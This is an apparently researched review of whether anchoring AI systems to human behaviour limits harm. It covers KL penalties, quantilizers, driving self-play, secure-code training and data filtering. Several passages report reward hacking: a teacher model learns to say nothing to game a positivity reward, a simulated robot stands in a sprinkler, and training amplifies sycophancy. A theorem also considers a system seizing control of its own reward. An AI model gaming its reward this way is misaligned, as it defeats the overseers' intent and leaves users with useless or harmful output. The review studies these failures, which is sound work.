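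The bound doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved or on how much they demonstrated. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in someone's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe budget barely grows with more data. They liken this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

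The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within the budget. It predicts danger only if we also assume that the system is capable enough to find that policy and that near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as the system taking control of its own reward. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, and a neural network may give such switches far more or far less probability than the ideal imitator does.

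### The silent teacher

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. The anchor was the base version of Mixtral, which also wrote the student's lines. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

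The researchers first tried the usual constant penalty per token but could not find a good setting. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, or the teacher never learned anything. They instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

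The teachers with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, and short turns leave room for more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added very little. These teachers also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The teachers with 10 nats used most of their budget on the same strategy but could not keep it up completely.

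GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor and 10 nats | Anchor, 84.7% | Anchor, 71.0% |
| Anchor and 20 nats | Anchor, 88.7% | Anchor, 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones when the budget was 10 nats and more frequent when it was 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

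They also argue that these teachers are further from real people than from Mixtral. If a policy always shows a behaviour and this uses 10 nats of KL divergence, the behaviour has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the anchor. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They are probably right, but nobody counted silent teachers in Mixtral's training data, so the gap between the model and real people is an estimate.

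The experiment is good evidence that a policy can use a modest KL budget to push a language model into a simple pattern and keep it there. It is weaker evidence for the theorem because, as the researchers note, silence is simple in itself, while the theorem concerns policies that are simple to describe because they maximise reward. A silent teacher is also useless rather than dangerous, and the experiment doesn't show how easily a policy could reach a dangerous behaviour in the same way.

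### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the anchor. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability found in any of them. Suppose one model predicts a 70% chance that a driver will brake and a 30% chance that the driver will swerve, while another predicts 90% and 10%. The cautious imitator brakes 70% of the time and swerves 10% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks a person what to do.

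If the set contains the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A system's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a budget that limits the first also limits the second. The designers can make the chance of losing the true model as small as they like by keeping more models in the set, but the imitator will then ask for help more often. Under the theory's assumptions, these requests eventually become rare.

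This would let us use the human harm rate to calculate the limits again, but it wouldn't lower that rate. If programmers answer a request insecurely 40% of the time, the cautious imitator may do so up to 40% of the time, and a policy within the budget may do so even more often. The proposal also has no practical version yet. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, and where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend substituting a handful of neural networks without a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant explanation.

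Real imitators can also fail by being too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied imitators for simulated robots that predict each movement as a normal distribution. Away from the demonstrations, the predicted spread shrank towards zero. The penalty for deviating by a distance d is roughly d²/(2σ²), where σ is the spread, so a tenfold drop in σ makes the penalty for the same deviation a hundred times larger. The robots then learned slowly or badly, because the penalty forced them to follow the imitators' poor guesses.

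Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a type of model whose predictions spread out more the further it gets from the demonstrations. That helped the robots learn, but it also weakens the constraint in unfamiliar situations, where Cohen and colleagues see the danger. An imitator that asks for help avoids both problems if someone is available to answer.

### Stronger penalties than KL

The most developed alternative is the chi-squared divergence, the average over the policy's actions of the density ratio minus one. Making an action 1,000 times as likely adds 6.9 to the average under KL and 999 under chi-squared, each weighted by how often the policy takes the action. By the same argument as for KL, a chi-squared budget of C limits the harm rate to

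p′ ≤ p + √(C × p × (1 − p)).

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 9. If we limit only the chi-squared divergence, with C = 9, the probability of a harm can rise from 0.1% to 9.6%, or from one in a million to 0.3%. These limits are much lower than the 43% and 20% that a KL budget of 2.3 nats allows, but still much higher than the quantilizer's 1% and 0.001%, because the quantilizer limits every density ratio and not just an average.

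Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties. The highest density ratio is then 1 + reward range/β, up to a constant factor, instead of exp(reward range/β). With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is roughly 11 instead of 22,000.

A chi-squared penalty also comes with a guarantee about true performance, if the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved the first version, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a related one. Let r be the correlation and z the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. The true reward, also in standard deviations, then rises by at least

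r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − z²).

In the earlier example with three possible outputs, the correlation was 0.88 and the proxy ranked the rarest and worst output highest. Choosing from the top half has a chi-squared divergence of 0.96, for which the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.84 standard deviations. The actual gain is 0.88. Choosing from the top 2% has a divergence of 49, for which the formula allows a loss of up to 2.2 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 2.2. A developer who knew the correlation could have seen that mild selection was safe and strong selection was not. In practice, the developer would have to estimate the correlation from a sample of true rewards, which can easily miss the rare outputs that matter most.

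Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several simulations. They also tried applying them to the states and actions that a policy visits over time, instead of to its choice of action in each state. These are the true rewards (higher is better):

| Penalty | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −29.6 | −599 | 2.4 |
| KL on actions | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
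| KL on visited states and actions | −11.7 | −48.9 | 6.9 |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| Base policy, for comparison | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |

In the insulin simulation, nearly all of the improvement came from penalising unusual states, and the choice of divergence made little difference. In the tomato game, where a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered, chi-squared helped much more than KL. With a language model, the two penalties gave almost the same result (16.9 for chi-squared and 16.8 for KL, against 16.4 for the base policy). The comparison somewhat overstates how well each penalty would work in practice, because the researchers report results at the strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer with only a proxy could not identify.

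Some alternatives to KL can be less strict, such as total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from some actions to others, however rare those actions were. A limit of 5% would let a policy spend 5% of its time doing something people never do, which would make the KL divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of the person.

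Developers can also improve the proxy itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't fix the proxy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Policies trained with that reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one, while those trained with the ordinary reward model still required the penalty.

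Some developers have dropped the penalty. The Wasserstein paper cites two large training projects from 2025 that improved language models' reasoning without it, so the penalty is less common than it was when Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024. Models trained this way still start from human text, but their training objective doesn't keep them near it, so the harm rate of that text doesn't limit theirs.

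## Can a system anchored to human behaviour do less harm than the people it copies?

An anchored system can do much less harm than its anchor if the reward penalises that harm. In simulated traffic, anchored driving policies fail far less often than the behavioural clones they are anchored to, but they still collide more often than the recorded drivers. Harms that don't affect the reward tend to stay near the anchor's rate.

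### When the reward punishes the harm

Quantilizers and KL penalties set upper limits on harm, and a policy approaches those limits only if the reward favours harm. If the reward penalises a type of harm, its rate can fall well below the anchor's. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, for example, a harm rate of 5.6% falls to 0.8% if harmful actions receive one unit less reward than harmless ones.

A system can stop doing even a very common harm while diverging little from human behaviour. If 40% of human actions do that harm, the KL divergence is only 0.5 nats. But all the remaining actions then become more likely, including harmful ones that the reward doesn't penalise. Suppose 40% of programs contain a flaw that the reward penalises, and another 1% contain only a flaw that it doesn't. Eliminating the programs with the penalised flaw raises the share with the other flaw to 1.7%.

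Training can make a harmful behaviour more common even when outputs with that behaviour get a lower reward on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that KL-penalised training amplifies a bad behaviour if it is overrepresented among the anchor's high-reward outputs. More exactly, the behaviour becomes more common if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher over the anchor's outputs with the behaviour than over those without it. Here β is the weight on the KL penalty, and when it is small, this average depends mostly on the highest rewards.

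In an invented example, all secure programs score 0.6, nine tenths of vulnerable programs score 0.4, and the other tenth score 1 because they are very fast. Vulnerable programs average 0.46, so the reward seems to discourage them. If 5.6% of programs are vulnerable to begin with, that rate falls to 5.0% with β = 1 but rises to 25% with β = 0.1.

### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

The best recent test of an anchored system comes from driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies through self-play, in which each policy drives alongside copies of itself. A simulated car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. To anchor the policies to human behaviour, the researchers trained models, called clones, to imitate between 10 minutes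 and 30 hours of human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They then penalised each policy for diverging from its clone, as measured by KL divergence. Each policy had the equivalent of 63 years of practice.

They then let each policy drive one car in 10,000 unseen nine-second scenes, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. For comparison, they tested SMART, an imitation model trained on the full dataset:

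| Policy | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play, anchored | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, anchored | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, anchored | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play, anchored | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

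With at least 30 minutes of data, the anchor cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds. The differences between 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.8% are within the margins of error. With only ten minutes of data, the car had more collisions in total than with no anchor.

The reward penalized collisions in every self-play run, so the improvement must come from something in the human data that the reward leaves out. Part of it is a slower pace. Discounting later rewards in training encourages a policy to hurry, and the unanchored policy finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the anchored one. The anchored policy also kept larger gaps and gave way at intersections. Its collisions were milder too, and those that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from about 50 to about one.

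The off-road rate, by contrast, roughly doubled, although the reward punished leaving the road as heavily as colliding. Added together, at-fault collisions and off-road events come to 2.7% without an anchor, 2.8% with the ten-minute anchor and 1.8% to 2.1% with the others, so the overall gain was smaller than the collision figures suggest. The anchor is a likely cause of the extra off-road events. When the researchers replayed the drivers' recorded actions in the simulator, the car left the road in 0.8% of scenes, or 1.2% after they had rounded the actions to a fixed set of steps. The clones learned from the rounded actions, and the penalty used KL(anchor‖policy), the order that heavily penalises a policy for dropping the anchor's bad behaviour.

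Training also used more than the thirty minutes of human demonstrations. The practice scenes took their roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recordings. When it practised on only 10 such scenes, the policy with the 30-minute anchor caused collisions 14% of the time. Some of the demonstrations may not have come from human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues write that expert drivers controlled the recording cars by hand, but Karnchanachari and colleagues list Waymo's dataset among those in which the recording car sometimes drove itself.

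### Safer than the clone, but not than the drivers

An anchored system can be far more reliable than its anchor. In replayed traffic, the clones reached their destination without colliding or leaving the road in 24% to 67% of scenes, depending on how much data they had learned from. The policies anchored to them did so in 94% to 98%.

Replaying the recorded drivers' actions produced no collisions, or 0.4% after rounding, while the anchored policies collided in 1.4% to 3.9% of scenes. This comparison favours the humans, because the surrounding traffic had reacted to them when the recordings were made and could not react to the policies. Still, it gives no evidence that the policies do less harm than the people.

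An earlier study shows how much harm can enter the data after the driving is over. For *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024), the researchers also cloned 30 minutes of recordings, but with a much slower simulator that allowed less than a hundredth as much practice. Recordings store positions, and a clone needs actions, so they inferred each car's acceleration and steering and rounded them to 651 combinations. Cars moved along their recorded positions never crashed or left the road. Cars driven by the rounded actions often did, because small errors added up. These are the results for a randomly chosen car in replayed traffic:

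| What controlled the car | Left the road | Collided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded actions, rounded | 12.2% | 4.3% |
| Clone | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no anchor | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play, anchored | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The clone had learned only from the recording cars, whose rounded actions failed somewhat less often, with 9.2% leaving the road and 3.3% colliding. An auditor who watched the original recordings would have found a harm rate of zero, so the harm rate of an anchor's training data has to be measured after all conversions such as this rounding.

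Cornelisse and Vinitsky stress that the anchored policies learned to ignore many of the bad actions and left the road only 2% to 4% of the time. They measured that rate on the 200 scenes used for training, with copies of the policy driving all the other cars. In the table, which covers unseen scenes, the policy's off-road rate is 9.3%, only moderately below the 12.2% for the rounded actions, and its collision rate is more than three times theirs.

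The anchor again reduced collisions and increased off-road events. Here the only reward was for reaching the destination, and a car that crashed or left the road dropped out of the scene and could no longer receive it. The off-road rate rose as the anchoring penalty got stronger, which the researchers attribute to the policy imitating some of the clone's poor actions.

### What replayed traffic cannot test

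Replayed road users never brake or swerve to avoid a collision, so some of the simulated collisions would not happen on a real road. Counting only at-fault collisions removes many of these, but it also leaves out some collisions caused by bad driving. A car counts as at fault only if it hits a vehicle in front of it while moving towards that vehicle, so a car that cuts in sharply and gets hit from behind would not count.

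Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the policies in the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed other paths most often. They ran these scenes once with replayed traffic and once with simulated drivers who follow a simple rule and slow down for the car ahead. At-fault collision rates were:

| Policy | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No anchor | 4.9% | 3.8% |
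| 30-minute anchor | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3-hour anchor | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30-hour anchor | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Anchoring roughly halves the rate in replayed traffic. In reactive traffic the gain is smaller, and with the three-hour anchor it almost disappears. So part of the benefit seems to come from the car fitting in with traffic that can't adapt to it. The reactive traffic uses rule-based drivers rather than people, so the benefit among real drivers could be larger or smaller than in either test.

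The anchored policies' lead over pure imitation also narrows in the difficult scenes, where SMART's at-fault rate is 2.7%, about the same as theirs. The paper nevertheless says that the margins persist.

A policy can also learn the quirks of replayed traffic. At-fault collisions fell to 0.2% or 0.3% in that test for policies trained directly against replayed traffic, but the same policies had rates of 0.8% to 1.2% when driving among copies of themselves.

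A rate of 0.6% per nine-second scene is tens of thousands of times the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers, so none of these figures should be read as an estimate of risk on real roads. The simulations are useful for comparing methods, but they provide little evidence about whether any method is safer than a human driver.

### A larger reference model

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchored self-play to a much stronger imitation model. This reference model was trained on a large share of Waymo's recordings and took the whole scene as input, while the policy for each simulated car took only that car's surroundings. The reward deducted 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and the KL penalty had the usual order, KL(policy‖anchor).

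The reference model had a collision rate of 6% and an off-road rate of 9%, and the anchored policy had lower rates of both. The policy also depended surprisingly little on the anchor's quality. A small reference model scored 0.64 for realism on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy anchored to it scored 0.73, about the same as policies with better anchors. Chang and colleagues conclude that the reference model serves as a soft guide rather than something to copy exactly.

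Their results also show a problem with using realism to choose between policies. The standard realism score measures similarity to the recordings, including their errors. If sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to hit something, a simulated car scores higher for doing the same. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park, while the simulated car drove straight on. The simulated car stayed on the road but still scored poorly on how well it followed the map. A developer who picked the most realistic policy could therefore bring back some of the harm that the reward removed.

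### Code models with and without a security reward

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) tests more directly what happens when the reward stops measuring a harm. In it, Wu, Du and colleagues trained three code models on 24,000 programming tasks designed to invite security flaws. A separate model judged whether each program contained the flaw its task invited, and secure programs earned a higher reward. The reward also favoured programs similar in length and structure to the original model's answer, because an empty program would otherwise count as secure.

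The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose standard form, as *KARL* (2026) sets out, includes a KL penalty towards a reference policy. Developers can switch that penalty off, so the study is firmer evidence about the reward than about the anchor. The starting models had also already been trained to follow instructions, so they were not pure imitators of human code. These are the average results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two sets of security-related tasks:

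| Version of the model | Insecure programs | Functionality score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 52.4% | 57.3 |
| Trained with the security reward | 46.0% | 56.3 |
| Trained without the security reward | 51.9% | 59.7 |

The rate of insecure programs fell by about 6 percentage points with the security reward, while the same training without it made the programs work better but left the rate almost unchanged. With the reward, the rate also fell in the other two models, from 56% to 51% and from 52% to 45%.

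The remaining 46% is far above what the formula for a perfectly optimised policy suggests. One reason may be that the judge makes many mistakes. On four test sets, it caught 81% of vulnerable programs on average, and only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. A flaw the judge misses earns the same reward as secure code, so training does not discourage it.

Staying close to the original answers may have preserved some flaws too. When the researchers removed the reward for similar structure, the insecure share fell by another 2 points, but functionality fell by 5.6. Removing the reward for similar length raised the insecure share by 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues suspect the length reward steers the model toward small repairs to its original program, where secure versions are easier to find.

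The study has no human answers to the same tasks, so it can't show whether programmers would have done better or worse than 46%.

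## How much of the harm can filtering remove?

A good detector can cut the share of toxic pages in web text by 75 to 80 percent, but much of the harmful text it misses looks harmless. How much filtering helps the trained model depends on the kind of harm. Models trained without text on dangerous biology learn very little about it. However, a model trained only on the safest web pages complied with harmful requests slightly more often than one trained on all of them.

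### The rate after filtering

Suppose developers delete everything a detector flags from a dataset with harm rate p. If the detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, it deletes a share pr of the dataset that is harmful and a share (1 − p)f that is harmless. Harmful items that it missed make up p(1 − r) of the original dataset, so the new harm rate is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr − (1 − p)f).

For the toxic pages in Common Crawl, the audit described earlier gave p = 4.1% and r = 0.79. If f is negligible, the formula gives 0.86% / 0.968, or about 0.9%, which is 4.6 times lower than before filtering.

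False positives hardly change this result. With f = 1%, the remaining rate is still about 0.9%, though a little under a quarter of the deleted pages would be harmless. Recall matters far more, because filtering cuts the rate of a rare harm by a factor of about 1/(1 − r). The same audit's recall was 0.87 for sexual content but only 0.57 for ideology, so filtering would make toxic sexual pages almost eight times rarer and toxic ideology pages only 2.3 times rarer. The ratio of toxic sexual pages to toxic pages on hate and ideology would fall from more than 5:1 to less than 2:1.

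When the harm rate is 4.6 times lower, a quantilizer can use a q 4.6 times smaller with the same cap on harm. To keep toxic pages below 10% of its output, it needs a q of at least 0.41 when anchored to the unfiltered pages, but only 0.09 when anchored to the filtered ones. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the smaller q raises the average score from 0.9 to 1.8 standard deviations above the human mean. Filtering helps less under a KL budget. With a budget of 1 nat, the same filtering lowers the highest possible harm rate only from 52% to 35%.

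### Why a second detector finds less

Detectors tend to miss the same pages, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. All of them easily catch a page full of slurs, for example, but often miss a politely worded false claim about a vaccine. If each detector missed 21% of toxic pages and their mistakes were independent, two would together miss only 4.4% (0.21 × 0.21), and three only 0.9%.

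Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of toxic pages are blatant and 20% are subtle. Each detector catches 95% of the blatant pages and 15% of the subtle ones, which gives the same overall recall of 79%. Even if the detectors' mistakes are independent within each group, the results are much worse than multiplying the miss rates suggests:

| Detectors used | Missed if all mistakes were independent | Missed in the example | Subtle share of what remains |
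| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 81% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 14.7% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 12.3% | nearly 100% |

The second detector is as good as the first, but it catches only 30% of the toxic pages the first one missed. False positives also add up, unless both detectors wrongly flag the same pages. Developers can instead have the second detector review only the pages the first one flagged. This reduces false positives, but it can't catch anything the first one missed.

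The remaining harm may also be the kind that a proxy reward fails to penalise. Suppose a quantilizer's proxy gives blatantly toxic pages low scores but scores subtly toxic ones the same as harmless ones. On the unfiltered pages, about 0.85% of the quantilizer's output would be toxic, all of it subtle. After filtering with one detector, the figure would be 0.72%. Filtering would cut the anchor's harm rate, and with it the quantilizer's cap, by almost four fifths, but it would cut the toxic share of the quantilizer's output by only 15%, because the proxy was already excluding most of the pages that the filter removed.

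### Code models trained on filtered code

Few studies have trained a code model on data cleared of insecure code and then measured its output. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran the most direct test. They scanned 113,811 Python functions with Bandit, a program that looks for common security mistakes, and about 6% were flagged. They then trained one copy of a small code model, CodeT5, on all the functions and another on only those that passed.

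Xia and Alalfi compared the two copies on five requests that invite security flaws, and only one showed a difference. When asked to check whether a user exists in a database, the model trained on unfiltered code put the username directly into the query, which would let an attacker change the query. The model trained on filtered code used placeholders, the standard protection. Neither function would run without corrections. On three of the other requests, both models produced code too broken to judge its security. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

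In the much larger experiment by Improta and colleagues, described earlier, filtering the fine-tuning data cut the share of flagged functions in the model's output from 5.85% to 2.16%. But most of that improvement came from problems such as useless code and missing parentheses. Their breakdown by category implies that security findings fell from about 5,000 to 2,800, or 45%, while maintainability findings fell by 71%. The model fine-tuned on the filtered data solved 50% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 51% for the model fine-tuned on the unfiltered data, so filtering reduced its ability little or not at all.

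The model produced about as many security findings before any fine-tuning as it did after fine-tuning on the unfiltered functions, so some of the findings that remain after filtering may come from its original training.

The 45% could also overstate the improvement, because the researchers used Semgrep both to filter the data and to score the output. A flaw that Semgrep can't recognise would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the results. Two of the researchers checked 400 findings by hand and judged almost 98% correct, but they did not measure how many flaws Semgrep misses, and the rate after filtering depends on that.

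A third study shows more clearly which flaws survive filtering. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected about 140,000 Python snippets that passed three scanners, some only after repairs. They fine-tuned eight code models on these snippets, using methods that train a small number of added parameters and leave the original model unchanged. They then tested the models on 81 prompts associated with 13 types of weakness.

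The best methods reduced command injection and database injection by about 92%, but hardly changed path traversal or passwords written into the code. Lee and colleagues attribute this to context. An injection flaw usually has a recognisable form, such as a query assembled from pieces of text, but whether a file path is dangerous depends on where it came from and which files the program is meant to share. Chatbots also reproduced path traversal in 76 of 80 file servers, so filtering may do little for one of the flaws that models repeat most often.

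For the largest model, the share of programs that both compiled and passed the security checks rose from 67% to 81% after adjustment on filtered snippets. About half of that gain came from more programs compiling. These results don't isolate the effect of filtering, because the adjusted models were compared with the original models and not with models adjusted on unfiltered snippets. The sampling method had a larger effect. Before any adjustment, the same model's share rose from 36% with greedy decoding to 80% with the most random setting.

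All three studies filtered only the data for a late stage of training, so they can't show how much further the rate would fall if a code model were trained from scratch with the insecure examples filtered out. Some harm would probably remain even then, as it did in the image generator whose training pictures had passed four detectors.

### Removing knowledge

Filtering has worked best on specialised technical knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on biology that could help someone build a weapon. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. To build the filter, they had another model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong version of the filter deleted every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training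 data.

That filter deliberately favours recall over precision. For the last stage of training, the researchers also tried running a second, trained classifier on the flagged documents, and it labelled almost half of them acceptable. So the strong version probably deletes a lot of harmless biology, but the researchers saw no loss of general ability on standard tests.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to the dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

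The effects of filtering were also hard to undo. When researchers trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, the models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied later in training. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, which matters for anchors because developers usually fine-tune a model before using it as an anchor.

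But the filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the dangerous information. An assistant that can search the web could therefore recover much of what the filter removed. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using such passages, but it failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

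Filters can remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trying to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. If a news report about a war contains two sentences about a disease, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole report, while a token filter can remove just those sentences.

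Researchers trained a small classifier to label each token as medical or not, and then trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. Both versions removed as much medical ability as document filtering did, with less damage to the models' ability in biology.

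They measured the effect by calculating how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, replacing tokens had the same effect as cutting the computing power for medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The effect grew with model size, and the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

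These factors measure lost ability, so they can't replace p in a quantilizer's cap. A model trained 7,000 times less efficiently in medicine isn't 7,000 times less likely to give medical advice. It will often still answer, but the answer will be nonsense.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective. Developers with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, so that it catches more of the target text along with more harmless text. This worked for sufficiently large models, but the more text the filter removed, the worse the models became at other tasks. Rathi and Radford warn that models much larger than theirs might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

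### Removing behaviour

Filtering is much less reliable against behaviour that takes no special knowledge, such as complying with a harmful request. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. They gave every model the same later training, which included refusing harmful requests, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. At that point, they measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

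| Text used in the first stage of training | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| All of the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus less safe text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly worse, and all of the improvement came from text that the researchers added. They think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The standard and safety-trained models they compared in detail refused almost everything before the further training on mathematics, so the table mainly shows how well the refusals survived that training.

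*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, points the same way. It compared models trained on only safe text until the rewritten text and refusals were added, either at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. With ordinary sampling, and before any later training, the models that never received these additions were the least safe. The comparison didn't include a model trained on unfiltered text, so it shows that the additions help, but not that filtering does damage.

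Both studies measure a conditional rate, based only on responses to harmful requests. Filtering can still reduce harm on ordinary prompts, as it did for the code models. Rathi and Radford summarise similar findings from earlier work on toxic language, in which models trained on less of it produce less of it but are harder to train to respond well when a user brings it up.

They did not find this problem with medical knowledge. When they taught their models to refuse health questions, the model trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as the one trained on unfiltered data, and it refused few others. Their explanation is that a model can easily recognise a subject it has barely seen. Toxic text is harder to recognise because it mostly consists of ordinary words.

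O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour because precise technical facts come from a small set of documents, and a model can't learn them if those documents are missing. A tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on precise facts, so they suggest it can emerge from almost any text. When they tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

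This difference has a large effect on an anchor's probabilities. Suppose a dangerous procedure has 20 details, and a model that doesn't know them guesses each one correctly 10% of the time, independently. It would get the whole procedure right once in 10^20 attempts, and a quantilizer with q = 1% would do so at most once in 10^18. A model can leave out a security check without guessing any such details. Most of the harms in the earlier sections, such as insults, tailgating and insecure code, are similarly simple, so the results for dangerous biology are a poor guide to how much of them filtering can remove.

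### How many samples a guarantee needs

The 0.9% calculated for Common Crawl is an estimate, but a guarantee needs an upper limit. The recall of 0.79 was measured on at most 167 toxic pages, so the true recall could easily be 0.72, which would leave 1.2% of the filtered pages toxic. If the test set contained too few subtle cases, that percentage would be even higher. Running the same detector again wouldn't lower it, because the detector has already removed everything it can flag.

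The safer method is to draw random items from the filtered data and have people check them. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding nothing harmful in n items would be (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Upper limit to establish | Random items to check, all harmless | Resulting cap for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
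| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1% |
| 0.02% | 15,000 | 0.2% |
| One in a million | 3 million | 0.001% |

The caps assume that the model does harm at the same rate as the filtered data. This often isn't true, so developers should apply the same test to the model's outputs. A smaller q also requires more checking. Establishing a 1% cap takes 3,000 clean items at q = 0.1 and 30,000 at q = 0.01.

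These numbers are minimums. If the sample contains one harmful item, the developers need to check about 4.7/p items in total, and if it contains two, about 6.3/p. If 0.9% of the filtered pages are toxic, a sample of 300 would contain no toxic pages only about 7% of the time. The developers would have to check roughly 22,000 pages for an even chance of showing that the rate is below 1%, but only about 450 to show that it is below 2%.

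Harm rates differ between kinds of request, so each kind needs its own upper limit. To show with 95% confidence that one kind's harm rate is below p, developers need a sample of about 3/p items with no harmful ones among them. If there are 20 kinds and developers want 95% confidence in all 20 limits at once, they need about twice as many items for each kind.

The people who check the items can miss harm too. If they recognise 80% of it, finding none in 3,000 items puts the upper limit on the harm rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If they never recognise some kind of harm, no sample size can set a limit on it. This is a serious problem after filtering, because most of the remaining harm is subtle.

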